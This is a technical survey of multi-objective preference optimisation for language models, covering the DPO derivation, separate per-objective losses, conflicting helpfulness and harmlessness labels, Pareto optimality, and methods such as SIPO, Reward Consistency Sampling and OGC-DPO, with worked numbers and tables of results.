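# Multi-objective preference optimisation of language models with a separate loss for each objective

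## Preference training and the problem of several objectives

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using comparisons between responses. This stage comes after pretraining, where the model learns to predict text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate example answers. Developers collect judgements instead of writing rules because people recognise acceptable behaviour much more easily than they can spell it out, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

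People or AI systems can judge responses on different qualities, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or conciseness, and each of these qualities is called an *objective*. Multi-objective preference optimisation trains a model on several objectives together. In one family of methods, each objective has its own dataset of comparisons and its own loss (a number that training is meant to reduce), and the developer minimises all the losses at once.

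### From comparisons to rewards

Each data point is a *preference pair*, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as better under a stated objective. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a typical procedure. A crowdworker reads a prompt and two model-written responses, then marks the more helpful or more harmless one, depending on the task. The developers collected helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately, and for harmlessness they asked workers to write prompts likely to draw out harmful answers.

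To turn such choices into something a model can learn from, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. It assigns every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$. The probability that one response wins is the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference in reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

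A reward difference of 0 gives even odds, a difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged. The model also assumes that a single score determines all the labels, so that any disagreement between labellers is noise. This assumption fails when there are several objectives.

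Given rewards, the training goal is to raise the average reward without moving far from the starting point. Call the language model being trained the *policy* $\pi$, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and call the frozen copy of the starting model the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The goal is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

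The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this term penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model. (Halpern and colleagues write $\beta$ for the inverse of this coefficient, so a large $\beta$ in their formulas means a weak penalty.) The penalty is needed because a learned reward is reliable only for responses like those it was fitted on, and because a policy trained on reward alone can collapse onto one high-scoring answer.

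Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two stages. Developers first fit a separate reward model to the preference pairs. The policy then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), updates the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

### Deriving the DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derived it in four steps in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

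**The optimal policy for a given reward.** For a fixed prompt, maximising the goal above is the same as minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$ over the policy's responses. Now define a new distribution,

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting it in turns the quantity to minimise into $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r) - \log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. So $\pi_r$ is the optimum: the reference model's probabilities, reweighted by the exponential of the reward. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and the first has a reward higher by 0.1. With $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy favours the first by 73 to 27;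 with $\beta = 1$ it barely moves, to about 52 to 48.

**The reward in terms of the policy.** The formula for $\pi_r$ is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between the rewards for two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same term $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels.

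**The loss.** What remains is the probability of a label, written entirely in terms of a policy and the reference model. Put the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi_r$, and choose its parameters $\theta$ so that the observed labels become as likely as possible. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the other, this means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y_w) - \hat r_\theta(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \hat r_\theta = \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

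The *implicit reward* $\hat r_\theta(y)$ of a response $y$ is beta times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability of that response to the reference model's. The *margin* is the implicit reward of one response minus that of the other. DPO is therefore ordinary classification, in which the language model itself predicts which response the labeller chose.

Suppose the reference model assigns the preferred response a log-probability of −46 and the other response −54. After some training, the policy assigns them −40 and −58. The log-ratios are +6 and −4, a difference of 10. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are 0.6 and −0.4, and the margin is 1.0. The predicted probability of the label is $\sigma(1.0) = 0.731$, and the loss is $-\log 0.731 = 0.313$. Before training, the policy and reference model were identical, so the margin was 0 and the loss was 0.693. If the labeller had picked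 the other response, the margin after training would be −1.0 and the loss 1.313.

The gradient of the loss weights each pair by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, so pairs that the policy ranks wrongly get the most weight. This factor was 0.5 at the start and is 0.269 now. Under the opposite label, it would be 0.731.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the implicit reward can represent every reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Dropping the reward model therefore loses nothing, provided that Bradley-Terry describes the labels and training comes close to the optimum. They tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In a film-review task with a known true reward, DPO obtained more reward than PPO for the same divergence from the reference model, even when PPO had access to the true reward. In summarisation,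 with GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. The proof and the experiments both cover only the case of one set of labels and one loss.

### What a single label hides

*Safe RLHF* (2023) gives an example of two objectives in conflict. A user asks how to become a serial killer. Response B is more helpful because it answers the request more completely and is better organised, but response A is less harmful. Two responses form a *conflicting pair* when one is better on one objective and the other is better on another.

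A labeller who must give one overall verdict has to weigh the two objectives privately, and the dataset records only the result. Pooling separate verdicts also loses information. If half the labels favour A and half favour B, a margin of 1.0 in either direction gives an average loss of (0.313 + 1.313)/2 = 0.813, while a margin of 0 gives 0.693. Training therefore settles on a margin of zero, as it would for two interchangeable answers. The pooled labels do not record that one response is useful but dangerous and the other safe but unhelpful.

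Conflicting pairs can be rare or very common, depending on the objectives. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, counted them in HelpSteer, a dataset with human scores on five qualities. The two responses ranked in opposite orders on helpfulness and correctness in 2.7% of the pairs with no tie on either quality. For helpfulness and brevity, the figure was 77.4%.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treated the objective behind each label in a pooled dataset as *hidden context*, information that affects the label but is not given to the reward model. They proved that a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to such data ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of beating the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give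 any response any score, so real training only approximates this result. A Borda count reflects how often a response wins but not by how much. A response that is slightly more helpful but far more harmful than another wins on helpfulness and loses on harmlessness, the same as if it were only slightly more harmful.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured the effect on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which half the comparisons concern helpfulness and half harmlessness. They trained three reward models and tested how often each agreed with human labels on helpfulness, and how often each scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into misbehaving.

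| Training data | Agreement on helpfulness | Harmful response scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Both, pooled | 68.2% | 25.1% |

The pooled model falls between the other two on both tests. A compromise of this kind may be acceptable, but the problem here is that the proportions of the dataset determined it and nobody chose it. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) likewise reports that a reward model trained on mixed objectives does not consistently come close to the single-objective models on the objectives they were trained for.

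*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) described an earlier case of the problem. Some of its policies over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness, which greatly limited their usefulness. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly remedied this. The share of the data in effect served as a weight, but a clumsy one, because changing it also changes which prompts the model trains on.

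Keeping one dataset per objective lets the developer decide separately how to weight the objectives. Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026) argue for this in *MGDA-DECOUPLED*, partly because it is fairer. If most annotators care about helpfulness and a minority about harmlessness, a pooled dataset would build the majority's preference into the model. With separate datasets, the developer still has to decide how to handle the conflict between response A and response B, but the data records the judgement on each objective.

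### Comparing models on several objectives

With one objective, the better of two models is the one with the higher score, but with several objectives neither may be better overall. The usual terms for comparing models in this case come from multi-objective optimisation. One model *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A model is *Pareto optimal* if no other available model dominates it, so any available model that scores higher on one objective must score lower on another. The *Pareto front* is the set of all Pareto optimal outcomes.

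Here are five imaginary models, with higher scores better:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 | 0.40 | on the front |
| Q | 0.65 | 0.65 | on the front |
| R | 0.40 | 0.85 | on the front |
| S | 0.60 | 0.55 | dominated by Q |
| T | 0.40 | 0.70 | dominated by R |

Someone who cares only about these two scores has no reason to use S or T. Choosing among P, Q and R requires a judgement about how much each objective matters, which cannot be derived from the scores. The front in the table is based on only these five models. A better training method might produce a sixth model that dominates Q, so a front drawn from experiments is always provisional.

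Training algorithms cannot inspect every possible model, but they can compute the slopes of the losses at the current parameters. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses these slopes to define a local condition weaker than Pareto optimality. A point is *Pareto critical* if no direction slopes downhill on every loss at once. Equivalently, some weighted average of the gradients, with non-negative weights summing to one, is zero.

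For example, suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$ and the two losses $(\theta-1)^2$ and $(\theta+1)^2$. At $\theta = 2$ the slopes are 2 and 6, so a small decrease in $\theta$ lowers both losses. At $\theta = 0$ the slopes are −2 and +2, so any step that lowers one loss raises the other. This is a *gradient conflict*, and the slopes cancel when each loss has a weight of one half. Every point from −1 to 1 is Pareto critical.

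In this example those points are also Pareto optimal, but this is not guaranteed for language models. For smooth losses, every Pareto optimal point is Pareto critical, but the reverse is not always true. A point where the gradient of one loss is zero is critical even if the other losses could still fall a long way. A proof that an algorithm converges to a Pareto critical point therefore shows that training stops where no direction lowers every loss to first order, but not that the model is on the Pareto front. The guarantee also applies to the training losses rather than to the quality of the answers, which is what users care about.

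### The forerunner: a weighted sum of rewards

Before DPO, the standard way to handle several objectives was to extend RLHF. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this method multi-objective RLHF. Developers train one reward model per objective, choose *objective weights* (non-negative numbers summing to one that set how much each objective counts), and run reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of the rewards, with the usual KL penalty. Each choice of weights produces one model, and repeating the reinforcement learning with many different weights produces a set of models that approximates the Pareto front.

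The recipe takes a lot of compute because every point on the front requires its own reinforcement learning run. On a safety task, Zhou and colleagues measured 13.8 GPU hours per model for this recipe and 4.0 for MODPO, their variant of DPO that includes the other objectives as a reward margin. On a question-answering task, the figures were 34.0 and 9.4.

Reinforcement learning is still used, however. No single policy generally maximises every reward, and *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls the weighted sum of rewards the dominant practical workaround. It lists sensitivity to the scale of each reward among the method's weaknesses, since a reward that ranges over hundreds will outweigh one that ranges over tenths, whatever their nominal weights. NVIDIA's *GDPO* (2026) addresses a similar problem by normalising each reward separately before combining them.

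### The steps of the task

Replacing the reward models with one DPO loss per objective removes the reinforcement learning, but most of the decisions still have to be made. They come up in roughly this order.

1. **Build a preference dataset for each objective.** The developer has to settle who or what does the labelling, what to do with ties, and whether all objectives share the same response pairs. Labelling a pair fully takes one judgement per objective, so the cost rises in step with their number, as Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, point out.
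2. **Define each objective's loss.** All the losses measure change against a frozen reference model, which makes the choice of that model, and of $\beta$, matter to every objective.
3. **Combine the losses.** The simplest way is to multiply each loss by a fixed weight and add them up. The alternatives are to put the other objectives inside one loss as a reward margin, to let the losses or their gradients set the weights during training, or to treat one objective as a requirement that the model must meet.
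4. **Cover several trade-offs.** Different users may want different points on the front. A developer can train a model for each, or look for a cheaper way to reach the points in between.
5. **Judge the result.** A low loss on preference pairs does not ensure good answers. Someone has to choose the prompts, the judge for each objective and the models to compare against.

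## Building a preference dataset for each objective

Each per-objective loss needs preference pairs labelled for that objective. Developers can label one set of response pairs under every objective, or build a separate dataset for each objective, with its own prompts and responses. The choice affects how much they can learn about conflicts between objectives before training.

### Shared pairs or separate datasets

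When the objectives share response pairs, each record holds a prompt, two responses and one label per objective. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* that this layout is common because it simplifies the annotators' work. It also lets the developer directly count the pairs whose labels conflict.

With separate datasets, the developer can choose prompts that suit each objective. This seems to matter for helpfulness. In *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through REWARD CONSISTENCY*, Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 10,000 safety examples labelled for both objectives, and another on those examples plus 10,000 general ones. Both were trained with the same method. The first model's answers were more helpful than the starting model's 62% of the time, and the second model's were more helpful than the starting model's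 77% of the time. They suggest that safety prompts leave little room to improve helpfulness, though the second dataset was also twice as large.

The drawback of separate datasets is that each label covers only one objective. The preferred response in a helpfulness pair may be the more dangerous one, and the developer would have to score both responses with a harmlessness reward model to find out.

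A third approach is to derive a dataset for each objective from one pool of responses with numerical scores, as Vári-Kakas and colleagues did with UltraFeedback.

### The datasets in use

UltraFeedback has 64,000 prompts with four responses each. An AI model scored every response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. Four responses make six pairs, and Vári-Kakas and colleagues kept a pair for an objective only if the two responses had different scores on it. If the four responses to a prompt score 5, 4, 4 and 2 on helpfulness and 5, 5, 5 and 3 on honesty, the prompt adds five pairs to the helpfulness dataset and three to the honesty dataset.

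In HelpSteer, people scored responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Preparing the dataset can shrink it a good deal. To build pairs for correctness and verbosity, Li and colleagues removed texts too long for one of their models, paired the remaining responses to each question, and dropped every pair that tied on either quality. They had 970 pairs left for training.

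**BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF** contain safety-related questions, each with two responses and separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Papers do not always distinguish between the two datasets. Chen and colleagues took their BeaverTails preference labels from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the file that Li and colleagues call BeaverTails-10K is named PKU-SafeRLHF-10K on Hugging Face. Results reported under the two names may come from the same pairs and so may not confirm each other independently.

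**Reddit summaries** come in pairs, with a human judgement of which is better overall. Chen and colleagues added conciseness as a second objective and labelled the shorter summary in each pair as the winner. These labels are free and contain no annotator error. But a summary that is one word shorter gets the same label as one that is half the length, and a summary that omits the main point can win.

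### Unequal sizes and lost magnitudes

Dropping ties leaves the objectives with datasets of different sizes. Vári-Kakas and colleagues based the number of training steps on the largest dataset and oversampled the smaller ones so that every step had a batch for every objective. If the honesty dataset were half the size of the helpfulness dataset, the model would see each honesty pair about twice in each pass through the helpfulness dataset. Oversampling prevents differences in dataset size from implicitly weighting the objectives, but the repeated pairs add no new information, and the model may start to memorise them if it sees them often enough.

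Converting scores into pairs also discards the size of each difference. A pair scored 5 and 1 gets the same label as a pair scored 4 and 3. Vári-Kakas and colleagues point out that this may lose a useful signal. This matters most for conflicting pairs, because the labels do not show which difference was larger.

Developers can still use the scores to decide which pairs to keep. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculated that a reward model's measured loss is closer to its expected value on pairs with larger and more consistent reward differences. Filtering pairs by the size of the difference improved reward models built on three open models, and the result also held for DPO. They studied data quality in general and did not treat competing objectives separately.

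### How often objectives disagree

The *conflict rate* is the share of conflicting pairs in a dataset. Two papers report it for three of these datasets.

| Dataset | Objectives | Conflict rate | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (92,858 examples) | Quality, conciseness | 60% | Chen and colleagues |
| BeaverTails | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 53.8% | Li and colleagues |
| HelpSteer | Three qualities | 11.9% | Li and colleagues |
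| HelpSteer | Four qualities | 15.9% | Li and colleagues |
| HelpSteer | All five qualities | 17.9% | Li and colleagues |

If two objectives were unrelated, their labels would disagree on half the pairs by chance. With $K$ unrelated objectives, at least two labels would disagree on a fraction $1 - 2^{1-K}$ of the pairs, which is 75% for three objectives and 94% for five. Compared with this baseline, the BeaverTails labels for helpfulness and harmlessness are close to unrelated rather than strongly opposed, and the labels for the HelpSteer qualities mostly agree.

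The direction of an objective also affects how often it disagrees with another. Suppose that helpfulness and brevity labels disagreed on 80% of the pairs in a dataset without ties. If a developer wanted longer answers and reversed every brevity label, the labels would disagree on 20% of the same pairs.

The conflict rate also depends on who wrote the responses and what scored them. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) used one reward model per objective to score responses from a model that had not yet had preference training. On BeaverTails prompts, the helpfulness and harmlessness models ranked only 26.1% of pairs the same way, a conflict rate of about 74%. The figure for HH-RLHF was almost identical. A developer who generates new responses should therefore measure the conflict rate on them, rather than rely on the published rate for the original dataset, before predicting how sharply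 the objectives will trade off.

### What conflicting pairs do to training

Raising the policy's margin on a conflicting pair lowers one objective's loss and raises the other's. To test the consequences, Li and colleagues trained models with MODPO and DPO soups on equal-sized datasets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. DPO soups trains one model per objective and then averages the models' parameters.

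Both methods did worse on HelpSteer and BeaverTails as the share of conflicts grew. At 90% conflicts, the best trade-offs from DPO soups were barely better than the model before preference training. Contradictory gradients cannot fully explain this, because DPO soups trains a separate model for each objective. Another cause is probably that when the more helpful response in most pairs is also the more harmful one, a model trained only on helpfulness learns some harmful behaviour too.

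Removing conflicts also had a drawback in the same experiment, because changing the objective weights then produced a narrower range of trade-offs. Li and colleagues conjecture that the less varied data kept the models from reaching the highest scores on single objectives. A simpler explanation is that if two objectives agree on every pair, their datasets are identical, so it makes no difference which one the developer weights more heavily.

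Some researchers replace pairs on which the objectives conflict, or select pairs on which the objectives agree. Others keep the conflicting pairs and try to work out which labels are worth having.

### Replacing conflicting pairs: SIPO

Li and colleagues argue that response pairs on which the objectives conflict are too common to discard. They propose SIPO, a four-step method for finding a third response that is better than both responses in the pair on every objective. They call this third response "Pareto-optimal", although their definition requires only that it beat those two.

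1. **Train and sample.** The developer trains one DPO model per objective on the original labels. For each conflicting prompt, the models then generate new responses together, with their next-token scores combined under six different sets of weights.
2. **Refine.** The models produce a short review of each response's weaknesses and rewrite the response accordingly.
3. **Filter.** The developer keeps a new response only if it beats both originals according to the implicit rewards of the single-objective models and of several merged models. If more than one passes, the one with the highest average reward is used.
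4. **Train again.** The new response becomes the preferred one in two pairs, one against each original. These pairs have the same label under every objective. An extra loss term raises the probability of the new response directly.

The process yielded 2,102 new responses from 2,500 conflicting BeaverTails examples and 369 from 582 HelpSteer examples. Separate reward models then scored the trained policies. On both datasets, SIPO achieved better trade-offs than MODPO, DPO soups and a weighted sum of losses.

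Two further tests help explain the gain. SIPO did not improve performance when Li and colleagues applied it to pairs without conflicts, so the benefit does not come merely from training on better self-written answers. Removing the filter lowered performance more than removing the rewriting did.

However, the filter is imperfect. On BeaverTails, the separate reward models scored the new responses as more harmless than the originals, but 0.4 points lower on helpfulness than the responses labelled as more helpful. By that measure, the new responses did not meet the definition on average. This may be because the filter used implicit rewards from the same models that helped generate the responses. Li and colleagues tested only two objectives at a time.

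### Selecting pairs on which the objectives agree

Xu and colleagues call a pair *reward-consistent* if the preferred response has the higher reward on every objective. In an earlier version of their work, *Reward Consistency* (2025), Xu, Tong and colleagues reported that the preferred response was no better on harmlessness in 40% of the pairs in HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer. In the 2026 version, they report that 60% of pairs are not reward-consistent for helpfulness and harmlessness together. The two measures are worded differently, and such figures depend on the reward models and the exact definition.

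A proof for MODPO and a related method shows that adding a second objective does not oppose the first objective's gradient on a pair if and only if the pair is reward-consistent. This is close to a restatement of the definition, since on a single pair an objective can only push the margin up or down. The proof does not cover interference between prompts. For example, training on thousands of consistent pairs about cookery could still change how a model responds to a question about weapons.

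In a more informative experiment, they took a model already trained for harmlessness and trained it for helpfulness on different parts of a dataset. The harmless rate is the share of responses to harmful requests that a safety classifier labelled harmless, and the win rate is measured against the model before any preference training.

| Pairs used for helpfulness training | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
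|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Inconsistent only | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Consistent only | 91.0% | 43.4% |

Training on the consistent pairs fully preserved harmlessness but raised helpfulness by only 7.45 points, compared with 36.39 for the full dataset. Xu and colleagues suggest that the smaller amount of data may explain this. That is unlikely to be the main reason, because the inconsistent pairs were also only part of the dataset, yet they raised helpfulness more than the full dataset did. In this dataset, most of what the model could learn about helpfulness was in the pairs that filtering removes.

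Reward Consistency Sampling builds new pairs instead of only discarding old ones. For each prompt, a model writes eight more responses. With the two originals, this makes ten responses and 45 possible pairs. Reward models score each response on every objective. The developer discards the inconsistent pairs and keeps the remaining pair with the widest score gap, either on the current objective or on a weighted average of all objectives.

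When Xu and colleagues trained for both objectives at once, the average of the harmless rate and the win rate rose from 63.6% with the original data to 86.7% with the new data. A comparison method that also generated new responses and picked the pair with the widest weighted gap, but allowed inconsistent pairs, reached 82.0%. Better responses and fresh scoring therefore account for about 18 of the 23 points gained, and the consistency rule accounts for the other 5.

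They also tried adding back some mildly inconsistent pairs, this time training for harmlessness first and helpfulness second. With 10% of such pairs, the win rate rose from 71.1% to 73.0% and the harmless rate fell from 84.4% to 82.1%. With 20%, the win rate reached 74.3% but the harmless rate dropped to 75.0%. Complete agreement was therefore not necessary, and the best proportion of inconsistent pairs depends on how much harmlessness the developer is willing to give up.

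*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) also favours selection. It found that DPO on a whole aggregated dataset deteriorated severely as conflicts increased, while careful selection kept performance stable. That result applies to combining labels from several objectives in a single loss, where contradictory labels cannot be told apart from errors. However, *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025), which deals with image generators, calls training only on non-conflicting pairs sample-inefficient. More pairs are discarded as the number of objectives grows, and with five unrelated objectives only about one random pair in sixteen would be free of conflict.

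### Buying labels one objective at a time: OGC-DPO

Because labelling costs money, Vu and colleagues' method, OGC-DPO, lets the developer choose which objectives to buy labels for on each response pair. The developer might buy a harmlessness label for one pair, a helpfulness label for another, and both for a third.

To choose, the method estimates how much each label would change the policy. Let $q$ be the probability, implied by the policy's current margin, that the first response in the pair is the better one. Let $p_k$ be an estimate of the probability that objective $k$ prefers the first response. The estimate comes from a small add-on to a frozen model, which is trained on the labels bought so far for that objective. The score of a possible label is

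$$u_k = |q - p_k| \cdot \sqrt{\phi^\top V_k^{-1} \phi}.$$

The first factor is the disagreement between the policy and the objective. It appears because the DPO gradient, averaged over the two possible labels, is proportional to $q - p_k$. If the policy already agrees with the objective, the label would not change the policy on average.

The second factor measures novelty. The vector $\phi$ is the direction in which training on the pair would move the policy's parameters, compressed to 4,096 numbers and scaled to length one. The matrix $V_k$ records the directions already covered by labels for objective $k$. It starts as the identity matrix, and each purchased label adds $(q-p_k)^2\,\phi\phi^\top$ to it.

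For example, suppose $q = 0.70$ and the estimates are 0.75 for helpfulness and 0.20 for harmlessness. Before any purchases the novelty factor is 1, so the scores are 0.05 and 0.50, and the method buys the harmlessness label. A second pair with the same direction and disagreement now scores 0.45 for harmlessness, because the first label partly covers that direction. Its helpfulness score is unaffected.

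This score favours pairs on which the objectives conflict, even though it has no explicit rule for conflict. If one objective's estimate is 0.8 and the other's is 0.2, the policy must differ from at least one of them by 0.3 or more, whatever $q$ is. When the objectives agree, the policy's disagreement with them can shrink to zero. However, a policy that has reached a sensible compromise between conflicting objectives still shows a large disagreement, and further labels may only pull it away from that compromise. The novelty factor limits this repeated labelling but does not identify it.

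#### The experiments

In each round, the current policy generated three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 3,000 candidate pairs. The developer bought 300 labels and trained on them. In the first round, the developer chose at random which labels to buy, because the estimates need some data to start from. The six rounds used 1,800 labels in total. All the methods compared had the same label budget and used the same trainer, CAGrad-Clip, which adjusts the combined update when gradients conflict.

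Vu and colleagues tested three models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, with two, four and five objectives respectively. OGC-DPO had the highest average reward in all nine combinations of model and dataset, the highest reward on the weakest objective in seven, and the highest win rate in six. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the largest model reached an average reward of 10.72, compared with 9.37 with randomly chosen labels. On HelpSteer, the same model scored 69.55, compared with 69.46, a difference smaller than the variation between evaluation runs.

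They then prevented the method from choosing conflicting pairs and used the same budget on pairs where the objectives agreed. Average reward fell in all nine settings, most for two of the three models on PKU-SafeRLHF and less on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. Without this restriction, conflicting pairs had made up 50–60% of the chosen pairs on PKU-SafeRLHF, 29–44% on UltraFeedback and 58–80% on HelpSteer.

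The results on PKU-SafeRLHF deserve more weight than those from the other six settings because its labels are less noisy. All the labels came from reward models rather than human annotators, and each was drawn at random, with the first response preferred with probability $\sigma(\text{reward difference})$. On PKU-SafeRLHF, reward differences of 5 or 10 are common, so the response with the higher reward almost always wins. On the other two datasets, the raw rewards lie roughly between 0 and 1. In one HelpSteer example, the more helpful response leads by 0.0195, so it has only a 50.5% chance of being preferred. If that example is typical, many of the labels were close to coin flips, and no selection method could have gained much from them.

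The same reward models produced the average-reward scores, so a policy could score well by learning their quirks. GPT-4o's win rates are a partial check, and they favoured OGC-DPO less consistently. The budget also gives every label the same cost. A human annotator who has read two responses to judge their helpfulness can probably judge their harmlessness for much less than it costs to label a new pair.

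### What would reconcile the results

The two sides disagree less than they appear to from their summaries. Vu and colleagues describe the other methods as treating all conflicts as harmful, but SIPO trains on the conflicting pairs before it adds new ones, and Xu and colleagues found some use for mild inconsistency. All three studies also found drawbacks to simply removing conflicting pairs. Removal narrowed the range of trade-offs in Li and colleagues' study, lost most of the helpfulness gain in Xu and colleagues' study, and lowered average reward in Vu and colleagues' study. SIPO and Reward Consistency Sampling improved results with new responses added to the data, whereas the no-conflict version of OGC-DPO added none.

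The training procedure could account for another part of the difference. In the main experiments of Xu and colleagues, the model learned harmlessness first and helpfulness afterwards. The second stage had no loss for harmlessness, so training on a helpful but harmful response could only make the model more harmful. OGC-DPO trains on all objectives for which it has new labels, using a trainer designed for conflicting gradients. A conflicting pair may therefore be useful in OGC-DPO even if it does damage in two-stage training.

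Conflicts also differ in how much a policy can learn from them. In an example from Vu and colleagues, a user wants help with a phishing website. One response refuses and offers to explain how to collect user data lawfully, and the other only refuses. The reward models score the first 16.87 points higher on helpfulness and 6.19 points lower on harmlessness. A policy can learn something about refusing constructively from this pair. Another pair consists of two bare refusals whose scores differ by about 2 points on each objective, in opposite directions, and this conflict reflects little more than phrasing. Binary labels don't distinguish the two pairs, and a filter that removes every conflict discards both.

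A direct test would start from one pool of responses and compare four training sets: all the pairs, only the pairs without conflicts, only the conflicting pairs with large score differences, and the original pairs plus new responses that beat both originals. Each set would have the same number of labels and be used to train models with both an ordinary weighted sum of losses and a conflict-aware method. The evaluation would cover several weightings of the objectives and use judges that had no part in the labelling. If the third set did well only with the conflict-aware method, the dispute would largely be about training methods. If it did well with both, developers would have good reason to keep the scores behind their labels and filter pairs by the size of the conflict, not just by whether one exists.

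## Defining each objective's loss against the frozen reference model

Once each objective has its own preference pairs, the developer computes a DPO loss on each dataset. For objective $k$ with dataset $\mathcal{D}_k$, the loss that Vári-Kakas and colleagues use is, in terms of the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$,

$$\mathcal{L}_k(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_k}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y_w) - \hat r_\theta(y_l)\big)\big].$$

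Every loss uses the same policy, the same reference model and usually the same $\beta$. The losses otherwise differ only in which response pairs their datasets contain and which response in each pair is labelled as preferred.

### One implicit reward for every objective

Losses that share a policy and a reference model also share an implicit reward. In multi-objective RLHF, each objective has its own reward model, which can fit that objective's labels regardless of the others. Here, a single implicit reward per response has to fit all the labels. If the helpfulness labels favour response B and the harmlessness labels favour response A, the helpfulness loss is low only when B has the higher implicit reward and the harmlessness loss only when A does, so a larger model or longer training cannot make both low.

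As a result, the average loss on a conflicting pair cannot fall below 0.693, the same bound as with pooled labels. In the Reddit summaries, quality and conciseness conflict on 60% of pairs, so the average of the two losses across all pairs cannot fall below about 0.42, even if the policy fits every other pair perfectly.

One way round this is to give the model more than one implicit reward. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) adds an output head for each objective. A head is the last part of the network, which produces the next-token probabilities. Running two heads together increased latency by about 13% and memory use by about 7% compared with ordinary DPO. The developer still has to resolve the conflict at generation time by deciding how to combine the heads.

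### How a label becomes a gradient

Take a pair with responses $y_0$ and $y_1$. Let $s$ be the margin of $y_0$ over $y_1$, and let $q = \sigma(s)$ be the probability, according to the policy, that $y_0$ is the better one. Let $Y_k$ be 1 if objective $k$ prefers $y_0$ and 0 if it prefers $y_1$. The loss on this pair is then

$$\ell_k = -Y_k\log q - (1-Y_k)\log(1-q).$$

Its derivative with respect to the margin is simply $q - Y_k$. The chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, in the form that Vu and colleagues use for choosing which labels to buy:

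$$\nabla_\theta \ell_k = (q - Y_k)\,\nabla_\theta s, \qquad \nabla_\theta s = \beta\,\nabla_\theta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\big].$$

The first factor is the policy's predicted preference minus the label. The second is a direction in parameter space that depends on the pair and the policy but not on the objective. The reference model does not affect the direction because it is frozen, but it still affects $q$.

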